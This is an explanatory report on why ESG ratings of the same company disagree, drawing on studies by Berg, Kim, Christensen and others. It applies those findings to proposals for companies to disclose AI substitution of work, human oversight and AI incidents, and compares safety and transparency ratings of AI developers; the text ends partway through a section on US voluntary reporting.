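# What disagreement among ESG ratings teaches about standardized disclosure of AI deployment impacts

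## What companies report about AI, and three tests for a good metric

Most large companies report every year on how they affect the environment, their workers and the communities around them. Specialist firms use those reports, along with other data, to rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Investors consult the ratings when they choose shares or press managers for change, even though raters often disagree about the same company.

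So far, this system barely covers companies' use of AI. A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services, and a *developer* is whoever built the system. A deployer may give the AI system work that its staff used to do, rely on staff to catch the system's mistakes, and harm customers when staff miss one. Hardly any company publishes figures on these things. Whether companies could publish figures that readers can compare is an open question, and the record of ESG ratings and corporate carbon accounting is the nearest thing to evidence on it.

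### Metrics, standards and ratings

A box of breakfast cereal gives an example of each. The grams of sugar per 100 grams on the side of the box are a *metric*, a single defined quantity. Food labelling law serves as a *disclosure standard*, setting out which nutrients a manufacturer lists and how it calculates the amounts. The letter from A to E on the front of many European packets is a *rating*, which combines sugar, salt, fibre and other factors into one judgement. In corporate reporting, tonnes of carbon dioxide are a metric, the rules for counting them belong to a disclosure standard, and an ESG rating combines them with many other things. If two manufacturers measured sugar in different ways, no formula could make their ratings comparable, yet people tend to blame the formula when a rating looks wrong.

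Three tests help judge whether a metric is worth standardizing. *Validity* is how well the metric measures what its name says it measures. *Comparability* is the extent to which equal figures from two companies mean the same thing. *Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is for a company to improve its figure without improving what the metric is meant to measure.

A metric can do well on one test and badly on another. A school's pass rate in a national exam compares well across schools because all pupils sit the same paper, but a head teacher can raise it without anybody learning more by keeping the weakest pupils out of the exam. A teacher's written assessment after a year of watching a pupil work may capture learning far better than the exam does, but teachers judge by different standards, so their assessments are hard to compare. Failing one test can also make a metric fail another. If some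 heads keep weak pupils out of the exam and others do not, pass rates stop being comparable, because two schools with the same rate no longer have the same results.

People who work on corporate reporting use a looser idea of comparability. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) define it as the use of standardized topics and formats, so that readers can follow a company over time and compare it with others. (Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.) They also want uniform methods and boundaries from one year to the next, which they treat as a separate principle, consistency. Two companies could satisfy both principles and still calculate the same metric differently. Their other principles include timeliness, clarity and accuracy, but not resistance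 to gaming. Accuracy doesn't prevent gaming, because a school that held back twenty pupils can still report an accurate pass rate.

### Materiality and the main standards

*Materiality* is the test of whether information matters enough to a report's readers that the company must disclose it. Under the usual definition, information is material if omitting, misstating or burying it could reasonably change the decisions of the report's main users. What counts as material therefore depends on who those users are. For *financial materiality*, they are investors, lenders and other creditors, who care about cash flow and the cost of capital. For *impact materiality*, they are civil society organizations, governments and academics, who want to know about effects on people, society and the environment.

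Suppose a bank with 80,000 employees closes a 300-person call centre in a small town and gives the calls to an AI system. The saving may be too small to interest a shareholder, but the impact on the 300 people and the town is material. The closure may also become financially material later, if customers leave or a regulator intervenes.

An annex to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) sets out the four main sets of standards:

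- The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), founded in 2021, writes investor-focused standards on the basis of financial materiality.
- The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) apply to companies under EU law and use both kinds of materiality; a revised version takes effect from financial year 2027.
- The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes standards on companies' impacts on the economy, the environment and people.
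- The SASB Standards, which the ISSB now maintains, give investors a short set of topics and metrics for each of 77 industries.

Materiality limits how much any of these can improve comparability. Partnership on AI points out that under the ISSB, SASB and revised European standards, a company should disregard even a listed requirement if the resulting information is not material. A blank could therefore mean that the company had no AI incidents, or that it had forty and judged them immaterial.

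### Three quantities and the people who would use them

The figures at issue concern three things. *AI substitution* is work AI does that people used to do or would have done. *Human oversight* is people's ability to notice and correct an AI system's errors before or while they cause harm. An *AI incident* is an event in which the use of an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, under a stated definition. Since these are an amount of work, an ability and a kind of event, there is no reason to expect the same conclusion about all three.

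Investors are the most vocal in asking companies about AI. According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management were pressing technology companies on AI by November 2025. They would use a substitution figure to judge costs and an incident figure to judge liability. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, write that investors have no common disclosure framework or set of comparable indicators for judging whether a company's AI is trustworthy. In the United States, an advisory committee to the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has recommended guidance on how companies disclose AI's impact on them, but the SEC may well not act on it, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related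 Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want companies to report AI's consequences for operations, customers and financial results because, they argue, legislators, courts and investors already understand those terms. They prefer this to rules that start from a technical threshold.

Workers have at least as much at stake and get less information. Partnership on AI writes in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) that transparency efforts "largely omit impacts on workers", and it wants workers to be an audience for disclosure as well as a topic. Staff and unions could bargain over a substitution figure, and some US legislators have proposed bills that would require employers to report AI-related job losses. Regulators would use incident and oversight figures to decide where to inspect, and insurers would use them to set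 premiums.

These readers rely on different documents. In one table, Partnership on AI marks incident reports as widely used by regulators, insurers, business customers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors and labour groups. Investors, by contrast, are marked as wide users of securities filings. The table is a general judgement that isn't based on a survey, but the difficulty it points to is real. One standardized figure in an annual report would not serve all these readers. An investor in a multinational wants one number for the whole group, the staff of a single call centre want to know about that call centre, and an insurer wants to know how many AI decisions there were for each incident.

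### What 50 large companies disclosed

The most detailed account of current practice is *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell that Partnership on AI published in November 2025. They read the latest formal reports available on 31 July 2025 from 25 technology companies and 25 companies in other industries, including finance, healthcare, retail and car making. These were more than 200 financial filings, sustainability reports, and AI reports and policies. They excluded websites and publicity material. For each topic on their list, they recorded whether a company covered it at all, regardless of quality.

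| Topic | All 50 | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws and regulations | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| AI's benefits for efficiency and productivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fairness, bias and discrimination | 64% | 80% | 48% |
| Need for human oversight | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Impacts on the workforce | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Forty of the fifty companies wrote that AI makes their business more efficient. Only sixteen wrote anything about its effects on their workforce, and five of those were outside the technology industry, although most companies that deploy AI are outside it. Even the figure of sixteen may make disclosure look better than it is, because the topic covered job quality as well as the number of jobs. Allison-Hope and colleagues were surprised to find so little, given how much companies disclose about their workforces in other contexts.

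Companies covered human oversight a little better, but mostly in documents that take little effort to write. About 32% mentioned the need for it in an AI report or policy, and 10% did so in a financial report. Of the six financial services companies in the sample, one listed human oversight of its models as an important safeguard. Mentioning the need for oversight does not show that anyone at the company can catch an error. The review's charts do not include AI incidents as a topic. The closest topic is the risk of cybersecurity breaches, data loss and system failure, which 80% of the companies covered by warning about possible events, without counting those that had happened.

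The largest gap was the lack of numbers. Almost everything the companies disclosed about AI's effects on people and society was a narrative description of principles, commitments, policies, processes and programmes. Many named a risk such as bias or privacy without reporting its trend, likelihood or severity. Companies in the same industry differed in what they covered and where they put it, so a reader comparing two banks would have had to search several documents from each.

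The review's figures are rough. It counted borderline cases as disclosures, which raises the percentages, and it acknowledges that it may have missed others in some 10,000 pages. The companies were chosen for a mix of types, with a tilt towards the largest, so the figures do not apply to companies in general. A full reporting season has also passed since July 2025, and no repeat was planned. A much larger study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation had similar results. It used public disclosures and survey answers to cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, and found impact assessment and worker protections uneven, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. In a foreword to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the foundation's chief executive writes that companies are adopting AI quickly while their internal controls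 and reporting mechanisms often lag.

### The draft recommendations of July 2026

In response to its own review, Partnership on AI published draft recommendations in July 2026 on what companies should disclose about AI. The recommendations create no new requirements and follow the four-part structure of the existing standards: governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, the organization argues that companies need guidance on applying the standards they already have rather than another standard.

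None of those standards has an AI topic. A company that considers AI material reports it under the provisions for matters the standards don't cover: as an "entity-specific" topic under the European standards, as a risk or opportunity under the ISSB's, or as a material topic with disclosures it designs itself under GRI's. These provisions don't make companies' figures comparable, because each company writes its own definition.

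The draft does not solve that problem. Partnership on AI suggests metrics for job quantity and job quality, and for safety and AI incident reports, but gives no definition, unit or boundary for any of them. The suggested metrics omit human oversight, which the draft mentions elsewhere as an example of a strategy for preventing harm. Companies are left to judge which metrics are worth disclosing. Two competitors could therefore both follow the draft and publish figures that can't be compared.

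Partnership on AI gives two reasons for its caution about metrics. Metrics for AI are at an early stage, and many AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities are "not suited to numeric measurement". Time and effort can fix only the first problem, and the draft does not specify which impacts fall under each. The draft is also more cautious than the organization was eight months earlier, when it wrote in *Companies are Using AI More Than Ever*, its summary of the review, that further development of company-level quantitative metrics would be helpful.

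The July text still appears to be current. On 29 September 2026, Allison-Hope and Wallace described it as open for feedback, and in late November Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* programme page listed no later version.

Standard setters have begun to act, but mostly on matters peripheral to AI deployment. In July 2026, all 12 ISSB members voted to revise the six SASB Standards for technology and communications companies (ISSB, 2026). *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (ISSB, 2026), a staff paper, had outlined the alternative of addressing a theme such as AI across all 77 industries. Staff recommended the single sector partly because investors had named it a priority and partly because it was more manageable. That approach is sensible, but it means this phase will not add a thorough treatment of AI to the standards for banks, hospitals or retailers.

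GRI's plans come closer to what deployers do. GRI's *Draft GSSB Work Program 2026-2028* (2026) identifies AI and algorithmic decision-making as a gap and proposes a new standard on the impacts of digitalization. Work on that standard can start only once it is fully funded. GRI's *GSSB summary of the virtual call held on 1-2 June 2026* (2026) records that the standards board has approved GRI 106, on significant changes for workers, and that formal publication is on hold until 2027. The board discussed notice periods and whether companies should report on contractors and agency workers, both of which matter when AI takes over work. The summary does not mention AI, and unless companies also state the cause of each change, readers will not be able to tell a job lost to AI from one lost to a merger.

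## Why sustainability ratings of the same company disagree

Raters have scored companies on environmental and social matters since the 1980s, and their results still differ widely. A company in one rater's top tenth can be below average at another. The cause of this gap matters more than its size to anyone designing metrics for AI, because better figures might bring raters closer together if they disagree about what a company did, but raters who care about different things will keep disagreeing whatever companies publish.

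Earlier researchers had shown that raters differ in what they choose to measure and how they measure it, but they had only a small part of the data behind the ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) used the complete set of indicators from six raters to work out how much each cause contributes to the disagreement.

### How much raters disagree

The six raters were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The main analysis covers the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. It uses that year partly because coverage was good by then and KLD, the rater academics had relied on most, could still be included. The 924 companies scored better on average than those on the raters' full lists, so the sample leaves out many weak performers.

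A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average correlation across the 15 pairs of raters was 0.54, with a range from 0.38 to 0.71. Raters agreed most on the environment (0.53) and least on governance (0.30), although much information about corporate governance is public. Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters. It was 0.55, below the 0.667 that statisticians usually require for even tentative conclusions.

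Credit ratings agree with one another much more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues estimate that credit ratings correlate at 0.99, though this is a rough illustration made by converting letter grades from an older study into whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) quotes a 2018 newspaper comparison in which one credit rating explained nearly 82% of the variation in another, a correlation of about 0.9. For ESG ratings, the share was 13%, a correlation of about 0.36.

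Berg and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Credit raters also work from financial accounts, whose rules have had a century to converge. Another possible reason is that defaults are public, so a credit rater eventually finds out whether it was wrong. Of the three AI quantities, only incidents offer a similar check, and only when someone outside the company notices them.

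### From 709 indicators to 64 categories

Comparing the raters' data was hard because each rater divides ESG performance into different indicators. Moody's ESG had 38 and Refinitiv had 282. Berg and colleagues listed all 709 indicators, asked the raters about any with unclear descriptions, and grouped those that described the same attribute. They added a new category whenever indicators from at least two raters described an attribute that no existing category covered. The water category, for example, contains eleven indicators, including water recycling from Refinitiv and water stress from KLD.

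Grouping the raters' indicators produced 64 categories, only ten of which were covered by all six raters. These ten included energy, labour practices, and health and safety. Three of the six raters had no indicator on taxes. Another 94 indicators had no counterpart at any other rater, so each became its own category.

Next, Berg and colleagues averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used a regression to estimate the category weights that best reproduce each rater's published ratings. A weighted sum of the category scores explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other raters. When a rater had no data on a company in a category, they set that score to zero, which in effect treats missing data as poor performance.

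With scores and weights in hand, they could distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- *Scope divergence* arises when raters cover different attributes. One counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- *Measurement divergence* arises when raters measure the same attribute differently. One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of labour-related court cases.
- *Weight divergence* arises when raters give the same attributes different importance. Labour practices might count for a tenth of one rating and a fifth of another.

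### Splitting the gap between two ratings

Suppose two raters score the same company on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average company and +1 is one standard deviation better.

| | Labour | Emissions | Lobbying | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's score | +1.0 | +0.2 | not covered | |
| Rater A's weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | +0.60 |
| Rater B's score | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 | |
| Rater B's weight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.32 |

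The gap is 0.92. To split it, call A's score in a category *a* and its weight *p*, and call B's score *b* and its weight *q*. Let *m* be a common weight that applies to both raters. The simplest choice for *m* is the average of the two raters' weights, here 0.45 for both labour and emissions. The gap is then the sum of three parts:

- Scope: the total of *p* × *a* over categories that only A covers, minus the total of *q* × *b* over categories that only B covers. Here that is 0 − (0.2 × −1.0) = 0.20.
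- Measurement: the total of *m* × (*a* − *b*) over the shared categories. Labour gives 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675 and emissions give nothing, because the raters agree on them.
- Weight: the total of (*p* − *m*) × *a* − (*q* − *m*) × *b* over the shared categories. Labour gives 0.025 and emissions 0.020, which makes 0.045.

Measurement therefore accounts for 73% of the gap, scope for 22% and weight for 5%. Both raters treat labour and emissions as equally important, and B gives each less weight only because lobbying makes up a fifth of its rating, so even the 5% has little to do with priorities.

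For each pair of raters, Berg and colleagues pooled the ratings of all the companies and ran a single regression to find the one set of non-negative weights that best fitted both raters, rather than averaging the raters' own weights. They reasoned that if the two ratings still differ under these best-fitting common weights, the difference must come from the scores. The choice of common weights affects the split between measurement and weight. If the regression had given common weights of 0.40 in the example, measurement would be 0.60 and weight 0.12, with scope still at 0.20. The raters' own weights are estimates too, so the method splits the gap between two reconstructed ratings, which closely approximate the published ones.

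A company's gap can be positive or negative, so the average gap over all 924 companies would be zero. The study instead measures how much each part contributes to the variance of the gaps, using that part's covariance with the total gap. A part that tends to offset the others can have a negative share.

### Why measurement matters most

| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
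| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| KLD and Sustainalytics | 18% | 69% | 13% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |

KLD and Sustainalytics differ mostly in how they measure. KLD and MSCI differ mostly in what they cover, which makes sense because MSCI bought KLD in 2010 and the two probably draw on similar data. MSCI is also the only rater with indicators of how exposed a company is to an issue, which it scores alongside how well the company manages that issue. Much of the average share for scope is due to MSCI. Excluding the five pairs that include it lowers that share from 38% to roughly 23%, with roughly 67% for measurement and 10% for weight.

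Weight accounted for only a small share of the disagreement in every check that Berg and colleagues ran, so adjusting the formula would remove very little of it. The finding that measurement contributes more than scope is less secure. It held in 2017 data without KLD, and measurement's share rose slightly, to 60%, when they sorted the indicators into SASB's 26 broader issue categories. Under an alternative method of decomposition, however, scope mattered as much as measurement.

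The result also depends on how wide the categories are. Staff turnover and court cases count as two measurements of labour practices only because someone put both under that heading. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, no two raters would have had any in common, and all of the disagreement would have been scope divergence. Similarly, if one company reports how many AI decisions its staff reviewed and another reports how many they reversed, a broad heading such as "human oversight" makes the two figures look like competing measurements of the same thing, when they may measure different things.

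Raters also disagree when they score companies on the same category. Their scores on whether one person is both chair and chief executive correlated at only 0.59, although this is a matter of record. Their scores on membership of the UN Global Compact correlated at 0.92, when the correlation should have been 1 because the list of members is public. On lobbying, scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

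Raters also disagreed more about individual categories than about totals. Their scores correlated at 0.36 on average for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the environment as a whole, probably because some errors cancel out when raters add categories together. Those errors don't cancel out for a reader who looks at a single metric. This is a concern for AI disclosure, because the proposal is to publish a few separate figures and let people read each one alone.

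### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that measurement errors in ESG ratings are partly systematic. If the errors were random, an investor could get close to the truth by averaging several ratings. Instead, a rater that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others, even where other raters disagree. The paper calls this the *rater effect*, and psychologists know it as the halo effect.

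To test whether a rater's general view of a company affects its category scores, the researchers pooled the scores in all the categories that the raters shared and measured how much of the variation different labels could predict. Labels for the company alone predicted 22%, and adding a label for each combination of company and rater raised this to 38%. When labels for each combination of company and category were already included, adding the company-rater labels raised the share from 47% to 62%. A rater's general view of a company therefore explains about 15% of the variation in scores, beyond what the company and category explain. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because adding thousands of labels to a regression raises the share a little even when the labels carry no information.

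A second check used a regression that selects the most informative categories one at a time. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the overall rating. This is weaker evidence, since a well-managed company might actually do well in many categories. The effect was weakest at KLD and MSCI.

Nobody has established the cause. Raters may assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so that one person's opinion of a company influences all its scores. Another possible cause, which S&P Global described to Berg and colleagues, is that some raters don't let a company score well on an indicator if it leaves the matching question on their questionnaire blank, whatever it does in practice. A company that answers few questions then scores poorly across topics. Raters' commercial interests could also play a part.

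Human oversight is probably the AI measure most prone to the halo effect. Outsiders can hardly watch staff catch errors, so they would have to rely on documents and interviews, and a company's general reputation for being careful with technology can easily sway their judgement. Reputation is less likely to affect a count of jobs.

### Different peers, different scores

Most ESG raters grade companies against others in the same industry, whereas credit raters mostly use an absolute scale. Suppose a cement maker emits less carbon per tonne than nine other cement makers. It would rank first among them, but it might rank last among nine timber and glass companies. Two raters using these different groups could give it opposite scores even if they agreed exactly on its emissions.

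Kim and colleagues compared ratings of 1,742 companies that MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics all rated between 2013 and 2019. Raters can put the same company in different industries. Refinitiv put British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P Global put it in tobacco. Even then, the peer groups differed in size, with 36 companies in MSCI's tobacco industry in 2014 and nine in S&P Global's. Raters can also disagree about whole industries. In 2014, MSCI gave metal mining companies an average standardized score of −1.14 and S&P Global gave the same companies +0.12, even though mining is a tangible business with fairly standardized environmental reporting. For securities firms, which one might expect to be harder to judge, the averages were closer, at −0.16 and −0.29.

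To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues simulated the scoring of metrics for which Refinitiv and S&P Global held raw values for the same companies, which removed differences in scope and weight. When the raw values were also nearly the same, peer groups and industry classification accounted for about 30% of the remaining disagreement between the raters' industry averages, almost eight times as much as measurement. Most of the rest came from scoring methods, because one rater ranks companies on performance alone while the other also gives credit for disclosing data and publishing documents. When the raw values differed substantially, for example because one rater used total emissions and the other used emissions per unit of revenue, peer groups accounted for about half as much of the disagreement as measurement did.

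The 30% applies to simulated industry averages from two raters. In the actual ratings of individual companies, raters' different views of whole industries explained 4.68% of the variation in overall scores and 10.04% in environmental ones. These shares are modest, but a natural experiment suggests the effect is real. In 2014, 2016 and 2018, revisions to a widely used industry classification moved companies into new groups. Disagreement about the affected industries rose afterwards, while disagreement about individual companies within them barely changed.

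Berg and colleagues' method does not measure the effect of peer groups separately. It uses raters' category scores unchanged, even when they have already been adjusted for industry, so any difference between peer groups counts as measurement divergence. Part of the 56% may therefore come from raters who had the same facts about a company but compared it with different peers. If a company publishes the raw figure with its unit, readers can choose their own comparison.

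### When disagreement is not a fault

Some disagreement among ESG ratings is worth keeping. Early ESG raters served investors with particular convictions, including religious groups. A trade union pension fund may care most about labour practices and a climate fund about emissions. If every rater used the same scope and weights, neither fund could find a rating that matched its priorities. Berg and colleagues write that a variety of opinions on scope and weight may be desirable because users have different preferences.

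Specialization is also useful. Of the six raters, only MSCI tells investors how exposed a company is to water shortages, but in the decomposition its exposure scores are the main reason its ratings diverge from the others. Averaging the six ratings would obscure the information about exposure.

Agreement among raters does not guarantee that their ratings are valid. If six raters all copied a company's own count of workplace accidents, and that count omitted accidents involving contractors, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

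Raters' assessments of who chairs the board have a correlation of only 0.59, even though this is a question of fact. One way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values is to imagine giving two raters the same complete file on a company and asking them the same narrow question. If their answers match, they had disagreed about facts, but if they still differ over whether the company is good, they disagree about values.

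On this test, disagreement over scope and weight is mostly about values, while measurement divergence involves both values and facts. A rater who judges labour practices by court cases and another who uses staff turnover may both have their facts right but hold different ideas of a good employer. The choice of peer group can also be a value judgement. Some investors want to find the best tobacco company, and others think no tobacco company deserves a high score. Berg and colleagues call measurement divergence a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data, which seems a little strong given how much judgement goes into choosing an indicator. The 56% of rating divergence they attribute to measurement includes factual disagreement but does not show how large it is.

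Disagreement about values still causes problems when the ratings all carry the same label. Companies get mixed signals about what to improve, and a chief executive whose bonus depends on one rating may work on that rating and neglect the rest. Berg and colleagues argue that this discourages companies from improving at all, though they did not test it. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence from financial markets. Share prices moved more around a new rating when it was further from the other raters' scores, and the effect came from disagreement about whole industries. They suspect loan contracts are part of the reason. The interest rate on one general-purpose loan to Crown Holdings, a packaging company, changes by 0.025 percentage points for each step in the company's Sustainalytics rating, so the choice of rater can affect how much interest the company pays.

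The distinction suggests that a disclosure standard for AI should define the quantities companies report and leave readers to judge whether the results are good. This would address disagreement about facts without suppressing disagreement about values. If a bank reports that AI has taken over a tenth of its back-office work, an investor may welcome the news and the bank's union may dread it, but they need to agree on whether "a tenth" refers to jobs, hours or tasks, and which subsidiaries it covers.

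### Ratings of AI developers

Several organizations already rate the companies that build AI, and their results show some of the same patterns. The newest grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a rating led by Stanford University's CRFM, uses 100 indicators to score developers on how much they disclose about their models. Eight companies appear in both indexes.

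| Company | Safety grade points, December 2025 | Safety grade points, July 2026 | Transparency rank among the eight, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 3 |
| Google (safety: Google DeepMind) | 2.08 | 2.01 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 4 or 5 |
| Alibaba (safety: Alibaba Cloud) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 6 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 4 or 5 |
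| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | 7 |

The safety scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and the older grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta and DeepSeek share a rank because their transparency scores were within about a point of each other.

The July 2026 grades and the transparency scores appear to agree better than ESG ratings do, but eight companies are too few to be sure. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.8, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0.2 to over 0.9, and leaving out DeepSeek alone raises it to 0.93. The two sets of ratings also date from different times. The safety reviewers placed xAI fourth of eight in December 2025, when the transparency scores came out, and seventh of nine in July 2026. That change is nearly as large as the difference between the two raters' placements of xAI.

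The ratings probably disagree mostly because of scope, meaning the attributes each one covers. The transparency researchers ask whether a developer discloses information such as its training data, computing power, model design and usage figures, while the safety reviewers judge how well it manages risk, including its plans for extreme risks and its military contracts. A developer can openly disclose a practice that a safety expert thinks is poor. DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download, got 32 out of 100 for transparency, ahead of Alibaba at 26 and xAI at 14, but an F for safety overall. Even in the safety index's information-sharing domain, it got only a D−. That domain covers instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and public policy, whereas 34 of the transparency indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build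 a model.

Nobody could run Berg and colleagues' decomposition on these two indices. Both cover bug bounties, outside testing before release and whistleblower protection, so measurement divergence is possible. But the safety reviewers graded only whole domains, not individual indicators, and were free to choose how to weight the indicators within each domain. Even with full data, eight companies would be far too few to estimate the weights of six domains with any confidence.

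Weight divergence is easier to see in AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, because it published its weights. In July 2025 it gave DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's order. OpenAI scored higher on assessing risks and sharing information about them, while DeepMind scored higher on planning and supporting safety research. A reader who cared only about risk assessment and information sharing could have used the same scores to rank OpenAI first. The raters are not fully independent, though. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research and takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, another non-profit that rates developers. This overlap should make the results agree more than separate investigations would.

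How companies respond to raters also affects their scores, much as blank questionnaires affect ESG ratings. The safety index counts answering its survey as a separate indicator, and xAI, which had answered in previous editions, did not in 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and it acknowledges that a company's effort strongly influences its score. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The highest score in the index's history, 95 out of 100, went to IBM, which the safety reviewers did not grade.

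## Whether standardized disclosure makes raters agree

People who want stricter disclosure rules often point to the disagreement among ESG ratings. In *Standardisation needed to tackle divergent ESG ratings* (2022), XBRL International said that Berg and colleagues' decomposition of this disagreement strengthened the case for harmonizing companies' ESG data. Companies also want raters to change. In *Demand for ESG ratings remains strong but companies seek more alignment*, a survey by the sustainability consultancy ERM, 77% of companies wanted raters' methods to follow the main reporting standards more closely.

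The argument for standards has three steps:

1. Raters disagree because companies' data are patchy and inconsistent.
2. A disclosure standard makes the data more complete and consistent.
3. Raters who work from better data will agree more.

The first step is only partly true, because some measurement divergence occurs when raters choose different indicators, and better data would not change that. The second step depends on how much freedom a standard leaves to companies. The third assumes that people with the same facts reach the same conclusion. Researchers have tested this assumption by checking whether raters agree more about companies that disclose more.

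Some supporters of standardized disclosure never expected it to make raters agree. In an interview quoted in Tax Research UK's *WE need an IFRS for ESG* (2020), Michael Jantzi, then chief executive of Sustainalytics, called uniformity across raters "the height of lunacy", but he still wanted an equivalent of the international accounting standards for ESG disclosure.

### More data, more disagreement

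The best-known test produced evidence against the third step. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019), a draft of an article published in 2022, used 30,700 yearly observations of 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. Every company had scores from at least two of MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ratings were later called Refinitiv). The researchers put the scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of a company's scores. They measured disclosure by a Bloomberg score that runs from 0.1 for a company that discloses almost nothing to 100 for one that discloses every data point Bloomberg collects.

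Large companies disclose more, and raters may also find them harder to judge, so a link between disclosure and disagreement could be due to size. Christensen and colleagues controlled for size and several other characteristics. In some models they also used *firm fixed effects*, which compare each company only with itself in other years and so remove the influence of its permanent characteristics. In those models, a rise of 15 points in a company's disclosure score was associated with a rise of 1.41 points in disagreement, about 11% of the average disagreement of 12.3 points.

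Firm fixed effects don't control for causes that change over time. A scandal, for example, might lead a company to publish more and also divide the raters. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at laws and stock exchange rules that made ESG disclosure compulsory in different countries in different years, since companies did not choose when these took effect. After a mandate, the affected companies disclosed more, and disagreement about them rose compared with disagreement about companies elsewhere. Disagreement had not started to rise in the year before the mandate. They advise caution about this test because a small number of countries supplied many of the affected companies, and some countries with mandates, such as Greece, have still had very little disclosure.

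In Christensen and colleagues' explanation, when a company doesn't report on a subject, raters tend to assume the worst if the subject is important in its industry, and tend to assign the industry average if hardly anyone in the industry reports on it. Raters can therefore agree without any information from the company. Once the company publishes an injury rate, each rater has to decide whether the rate is good. If it also publishes deaths and lost working days, raters can pick different figures to judge it by. The researchers could not separate these two mechanisms because raters do not reveal all the metrics they use.

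The software company Workday, for example, adopted new GRI guidelines for its 2015 financial year, and its sustainability report grew from 54 to 98 pages. All three raters then raised its social score. Thomson Reuters also raised its environmental score, but MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

The 2022 version added a finding that matters more for AI. In a summary for investors, Christensen and colleagues explain that they sorted raters' individual metrics into inputs, such as having a diversity policy, and outcomes, such as the percentage of employees who are women. Raters disagreed more about outcomes, and disclosure appeared to widen the disagreement more for outcomes than for inputs. A rater can score a policy by checking that it exists, but needs some idea of what a good percentage would be before scoring a percentage.

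The measure of disagreement has a weakness, at least in the 2019 draft, because putting every rating on a scale of 0 to 100 does not make the ratings equally spread out. Thomson Reuters' scores had a standard deviation of 24.5 and Sustainalytics' only 9.8. If both raters placed a company one standard deviation below their own average, Thomson Reuters would give it roughly 26 and Sustainalytics 47, although they agree about where it stands relative to other companies. For a company that both consider average, the gap would be about 7 points. This difference in spread could explain much of the draft's finding that raters disagree most about companies with low average ratings. It may also have affected the disclosure result, since disclosure and ratings tend to rise together, though the researchers did control for the average rating.

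### The opposite result in the United States

*Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?* (Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied US companies, which could choose whether to issue an ESG report. Raters disagreed less about the companies that issued one. Disagreement was lower when reports were longer, and higher when they had a more positive tone or more "sticky" wording, the kind companies carry over from year to year. Reporting was associated with a larger reduction in disagreement when an outside firm had checked the report, and when the company followed GRI's standards at an advanced level.

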